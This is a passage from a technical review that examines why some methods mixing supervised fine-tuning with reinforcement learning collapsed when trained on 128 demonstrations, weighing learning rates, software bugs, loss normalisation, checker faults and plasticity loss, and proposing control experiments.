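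With a large data set, the model fails different problems from one batch to the next, and most of the other problems in each batch supply an RL gradient. But when there are only 128 problems, the gate can repeatedly apply the supervised term to the same few solutions, even as RL makes them less probable.

Yan and colleagues cap the length of the total gradient, which combines imitation and RL. Clipping the SFT loss, giving it a small weight, or weighting its tokens by a factor such as $p(1-p)$ would limit imitation directly. Replacing the SFT loss in HPT-G with CHORD's token-weighted version would keep the failure gate and limit each token's contribution to the imitation gradient. If the collapse disappeared, the size of the imitation updates would probably be part of the cause.

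### How fair the comparison is

In their intended use, HPT, ReLIFT, LUFFY and MIFO can all draw on a worked solution for whichever prompt needs one. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their setting removes this flexibility, so a low score with 128 demonstrations doesn't mean that the gates would fail with more data.

This defence is weaker for CHORD, which keeps its demonstrations separate from its RL problems and so fits the setting well. Zhang and colleagues also say the method is particularly useful for weaker models with limited expert data. As evidence, they report that a 3-billion-parameter model scored 41.9 on AMC when trained with CHORD-φ and 5,000 mathematics demonstrations, compared with 39.1 when trained with RL alone. The later test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about a fortieth as many demonstrations.

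A second reply is that the low scores came from re-implementations. CHORD's code accepts only mathematics problems with integer answers, so Yan and colleagues rewrote the method in their own codebase. They also tested every model at step 600, while Zhang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on a validation set. That difference could matter for a method that improves early and then stagnates.

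LUFFY's settings also changed. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduced LUFFY with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and chose $\gamma = 0.1$ over 0.01 and 0.2. Yan and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high because it improved LUFFY's results, so this change probably didn't disadvantage LUFFY. But their listed entropy bonus is a hundredth of the one in the original LUFFY paper. If they used this smaller bonus for LUFFY too, it could have reduced exploration and contributed to the low Pass@8.

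## Other explanations for the collapse

All the causes considered so far assume that HPT-G and ReLIFT-G collapsed because they combined imitation with RL on $D_E$. The evidence for this comes from six single runs by Yan and colleagues, in which only the two that used both signals on the demonstration problems dropped suddenly. If two of the six runs had dropped at random, the probability of it being that pair would be 1 in 15. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out, and a flaw specific to those two runs would produce the same pattern.

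### Learning rate

The learning rate scales every parameter update, so it can determine whether a disturbance fades or grows. Yan and colleagues raised the learning rate for several of the methods they compared.

| Method | Earlier rate | Rate in their comparison | Effect they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | Matches ReLIFT trained on the full data set |
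| ReLIFT | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | Much better results |
| LUFFY | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | Better results, but unstable at $1\times10^{-5}$ |
| HPT | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | (unchanged) |
| FEST | (new method) | $1\times10^{-5}$, falling to $5\times10^{-6}$ | No collapse |

No separate learning rates are reported for the "-G" runs, which presumably also used $5\times10^{-6}$. If so, the learning rate alone can't explain the collapses, because RL-G stayed fairly steady at the same rate and FEST's rate was never lower than HPT-G's.

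The learning rate may still matter when RL is combined with imitation. Yan and colleagues also trained plain RL with FEST's higher schedule. They saw no further improvement but mention no instability, whereas LUFFY became unstable at that rate. Unlike plain RL, LUFFY trains on $D_E$ and uses expert text, and one of these differences may have made large steps more likely to destabilize the model.

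Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, show that the safe range of learning rates can be narrow even when imitation isn't mixed into reinforcement learning. They took a 4-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT to operate simple web pages, trained it further with GRPO alone, and tested it on 55 episodes.

| Learning rate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No RL | 49.1% |
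| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 52.7% |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 49.1% |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 33.3% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0% |

One learning rate had no effect on the agent, while a rate four times higher made it collapse. At moderate rates, accuracy dipped and then recovered. At the two highest rates, the agent failed because it produced invalid output. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 prevented the collapse at $2\times10^{-5}$, but the agent then did no better than before RL. A schedule that gradually raised the rate and then lowered it also prevented collapse. Yan and colleagues used no KL penalty, so HPT-G lacked that safeguard.

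The exact thresholds won't carry over to a different model and task, but the study shows that GRPO can work normally at one learning rate and fail completely at a slightly higher one. If $5\times10^{-6}$ was close to the highest stable rate for HPT-G, a few large imitation gradients could have been enough to make training collapse. Learning rate and mixing would then both have caused the collapse, and changing either might prevent it.

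### Bugs in shared training software

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, published in April 2026, Limozin, Durech and colleagues traced much of the apparent advantage of mixed training to weak SFT baselines. They found two bugs in widely used SFT software:

1. **Lost gradients.** To save memory, training software splits a batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before each update. When the DeepSpeed library kept its optimiser on the CPU, only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimiser. The bug dates from September 2024 and affected other frameworks that use DeepSpeed, including OpenRLHF, TRL and Llama-Factory.
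2. **Uneven averaging.** OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each token in the smaller one counts nine times as much. Early versions of verl, a framework for RL, had the same fault until November 2025.

With both bugs, SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average score of 48.3 on six benchmarks. Fixing only the averaging bug raised the score to 49.1, fixing only the optimiser bug raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. A separate implementation in verl scored 53.8, which supports the diagnosis.

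LUFFY's SFT baseline was trained with OpenRLHF and ReLIFT's with Llama-Factory. Prefix-RFT, a method in which the model continues from the opening of a demonstration, took its baselines from LUFFY. SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason, a learning rate one-tenth of the others'. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT with SRFT's settings, the model scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 at the higher rate. They couldn't fully check the baselines for ReLIFT and HPT because neither team had published its exact SFT settings.

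The corrected two-stage recipe beat every mixed method on mathematics with both models. Corrected SFT alone beat them all only with Llama. The figures below are averages over six tests for Qwen and five for Llama. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT and took the other mixed methods' scores from the original papers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
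| SFT then RL, corrected | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 14.4 |

The LUFFY rerun on Qwen used a single seed and scored 3.8 points below the published 50.1, but the two-stage recipe beats the published score too. With only 50 RL steps, the recipe scored 55.6 using about 55% of LUFFY's computation and 41% of ReLIFT's. On tests outside mathematics, SRFT's published average of 62.5 was higher than the two-stage recipe's 59.9.

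This removes the main published argument for mixing when demonstrations are plentiful. It doesn't settle whether to mix when there are only 128, since the corrected SFT stage used about 46,000. It also doesn't undermine FEST's results, because Yan and colleagues compared FEST mainly with plain RL, which has no SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues add that mixed training might still help a model that has already had proper SFT, which none of the original papers tested.

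The bugs don't explain a sudden drop well. The lost-gradient bug affected the separate SFT baselines but not the mixed methods, which ran in verl without DeepSpeed. Both bugs also act from the first step, so they should weaken a run throughout rather than cause it to collapse partway through.

Uneven averaging could explain the collapse. Limozin and colleagues had to correct it in ReLIFT's SFT and RL losses, and Yan and colleagues built their code from ReLIFT's. Yan and colleagues also used verl 0.4.0, which probably predates the fix, and they don't say whether they corrected the averaging.

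A related choice, how to normalize the SFT loss, could matter more in HPT-G. If the code divides the loss by the number of demonstration tokens in each mini-batch, a single failed prompt would produce an imitation gradient about as large as a mini-batch full of failed prompts. Imitation would then stay strong even when the model solved nearly every prompt, which is when HPT is supposed to switch it off. Dividing by a fixed number instead would let the gradient shrink with the number of failures. This is a conjecture, but readers can check it in the released code.

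A faulty answer checker could also explain the collapse. Yan and colleagues replaced the standard checker with a modified version because the original sometimes froze during distributed training. If a checker wrongly marked every answer as incorrect for a while, measured accuracy would drop on $D_E$ and $D_I$ at the same time. RL-G would not collapse, because equal rewards give no gradient, but HPT-G would start imitating all 128 demonstrations. But plain HPT should have been affected too, and nobody has reported such a fault.

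### SRFT in two implementations

The results for SRFT show how much the implementation can matter. The paper that introduced it, *SRFT*, reports a 9.0% advantage over RL without SFT on five mathematics benchmarks, and its developers released a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. When Yan and colleagues tried the separate implementation of SRFT in HPT's codebase, training collapsed repeatedly.

Yan and colleagues tested the released model instead. It averaged 35.05, below the 39.79 of their own plain RL run, and they suspect that SRFT's developers used too low a learning rate. The failed version may have had a bug or a learning rate too high for two losses at once. Yan and colleagues don't describe its settings or show its training curves, and the link to SRFT's original code has expired. The released model is evidence only that SRFT can train to completion under some settings, so mixing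 both losses at every step doesn't always end in collapse.

None of the teams behind the five mixed methods appears to have published a direct reply to Limozin and colleagues by December 2026. The closest thing to a reply is in *When RL Fails after SFT*, where Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that these comparisons depend on the details of the SFT implementation and call a carefully controlled two-stage recipe a strong baseline. One of their co-authors, Yuqian Fu, has the same name as SRFT's first author.

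### RL that collapses alone

The tool-use experiments of Hao and colleagues give a more basic reason to doubt that mixing imitation and RL causes the collapse, because their models collapsed under RL alone. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B for 300 steps on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, in which a model must call several tools over a conversation. The model earned a reward only if it completed the whole task correctly.

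When Qwen2.5's reward collapsed, its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply and stayed high. Qwen3's training curve changed less sharply, with small gains that faded, but its final score was also close to zero.

Hao and colleagues sorted the outputs from different stages of training and found that the damage began before the collapse. Qwen2.5 kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate at first, but then fragments of tool-call formatting began to appear in the replies. RL kept raising the probability of these formatting markers, called control tokens, until they displaced all other output.

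They compared several ways of adding supervision. The scores are average percentages of BFCL-V3 tasks solved by the final models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| RL alone | 0 | 1.5 |
| SFT alone | 16.75 | 20 |
| SFT, then RL | 17.25 | 0 |
| RL with one correct solution in each group of eight | 1.5 | 0 |
| RL with hints for two of every eight attempts | 0 | 0.75 |
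| RL interrupted by SFT on failed tasks | 20 | 23.25 |
| The same, plus written analyses of the model's attempts | 25.75 | 19.5 |

Hao and colleagues found that supervision helped when it came in separate stages between periods of RL, but mostly failed when they put correct solutions or hinted attempts into the RL groups. They attribute the failures to a rapid shift in the model's outputs, caused by learning from text it hadn't written unaided.

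The successful interleaved method closely resembles ReLIFT-G. It applied imitation and reinforcement learning to the same 300 tasks, and at 60 tasks per step the model went through the set about 60 times. Yet here interleaving prevented a collapse. The method used only a few SFT stages, separated by at least 50 RL steps, and its demonstrations were sequences of tool calls rather than thousands of tokens of another model's reasoning. Combining the two signals on a small set is therefore not always harmful and can prevent a collapse.

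Qwen3's collapse after SFT seems to have come from a formatting mistake. To switch off the model's reasoning mode during RL, Hao and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section before each action, but the SFT examples had no such section. Performance first rose above that of RL alone and then collapsed. In HPT-G, a similar mismatch between the formats of R1's solutions and the rollouts could make imitation more disruptive than necessary.

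RL alone can also fail at a low learning rate. These runs used $1\times10^{-6}$, a fifth of the rate in Yan and colleagues' RL baseline. The data-analysis agent in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* also declined under RL alone, though not suddenly.

Still, tool use is a special case because a single misplaced marker can make a whole tool call invalid, and Hao and colleagues consider it more sensitive to such errors than ordinary reasoning. In mathematics, HPT-G still solved two thirds of MATH-500 after its collapse, so its output can't have degenerated as completely as Qwen2.5's. Plain RL and RL-G also trained without sudden drops in the same setting. FEST's own ablation is more relevant than the tool-use case. In it, a run on $D_E$ with no expert text collapsed, although that run penalised the model's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

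### RL that stops working after SFT

Too much SFT can also spoil later RL by making the model hard to change, which Liu and colleagues call a loss of plasticity. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples and saved it after 2 and after 32 passes. Between the two, accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024. They then trained both copies with the same RL.

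| Starting point for RL | Average before RL | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then Rejuvenation | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The averages cover eight tests, five of them in mathematics. During RL, the overtrained model had larger gradients but its parameters changed less, so the large gradients didn't lead to progress.

Rejuvenation, the proposed remedy, modifies the finished SFT model before RL begins. It first averages every parameter with its value before SFT, which halves the change SFT made. It then finds the neurons that contribute most to the model's overconfident predictions and resets them to their original values. The model gets worse at first but gains far more from RL. Most of the benefit comes from averaging, which alone raised the final score from 14.9 to 17.0. With an 8-billion-parameter model on tool use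 and general questions, the whole method raised the average score by only 1.4 points, from 52.5 to 53.9.

Overtrained models in this study improved less, but they didn't collapse. Loss of plasticity could help explain why some methods stagnated with 128 demonstrations, but a model that resists change should be less likely to suffer a sudden drop in performance. It would fit HPT-G's collapse only if the rigid model kept producing large gradients that eventually changed it in a harmful way. Liu and colleagues saw the large gradients but not the harmful change.

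### Predictions and control runs

The explanations differ most in what they predict for RL-G, which received no imitation and had no sudden drop.

| Explanation | HPT-G | ReLIFT-G | RL-G | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing on $D_E$ | Drops | Drops | Steady | HPT-G with imitation switched off before the drop |
| Learning rate too high for RL itself | Drops | Drops | Drops | RL-G at $1\times10^{-5}$ |
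| Learning rate too high once imitation is added | Drops | Drops | Steady | HPT-G and ReLIFT-G at $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Error in the SFT loss | Drops | Drops | Steady | HPT-G in HPT's official code |
| Faulty answer checker | Drops | Drops | Only the measured accuracy dips | Saved answers marked again by another checker |
| RL unstable by itself | May drop | May drop | May drop | Several more runs of RL-G |
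| Loss of plasticity | Stalls | Stalls | Learns normally | HPT-G resumed after averaging its weights with the starting model's |

RL-G's steadiness counts against a rate that is too high for any training, but it is weak evidence against occasional instability because RL-G was run only once. If RL-G collapsed in half of all runs, the chance of five more steady runs would be only 3%. If it collapsed in one run out of five, that chance would be about a third, and it would take 14 runs for the chance of all of them staying steady to fall below 5%. At four to five days per run, 14 runs would take about two months on the machine Yan and colleagues used.

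At the lower learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$, the model overfits $D_E$ more slowly, so a run that stays steady for 600 steps might still collapse later. Researchers should compare the runs at the same accuracy on $D_E$, not at the same step.

ReLIFT-G allows a more precise test, because its imitation and RL steps are separate and can have different learning rates. One run would lower the rate only for imitation, and another would lower it only for RL. If the first prevented the collapse and the second didn't, the size of the imitation steps would be the problem. The reverse result would suggest that RL had moved the model too far or fitted it too closely to $D_E$ before imitation disturbed it. If either change alone prevented the collapse, both causes would be necessary for it.
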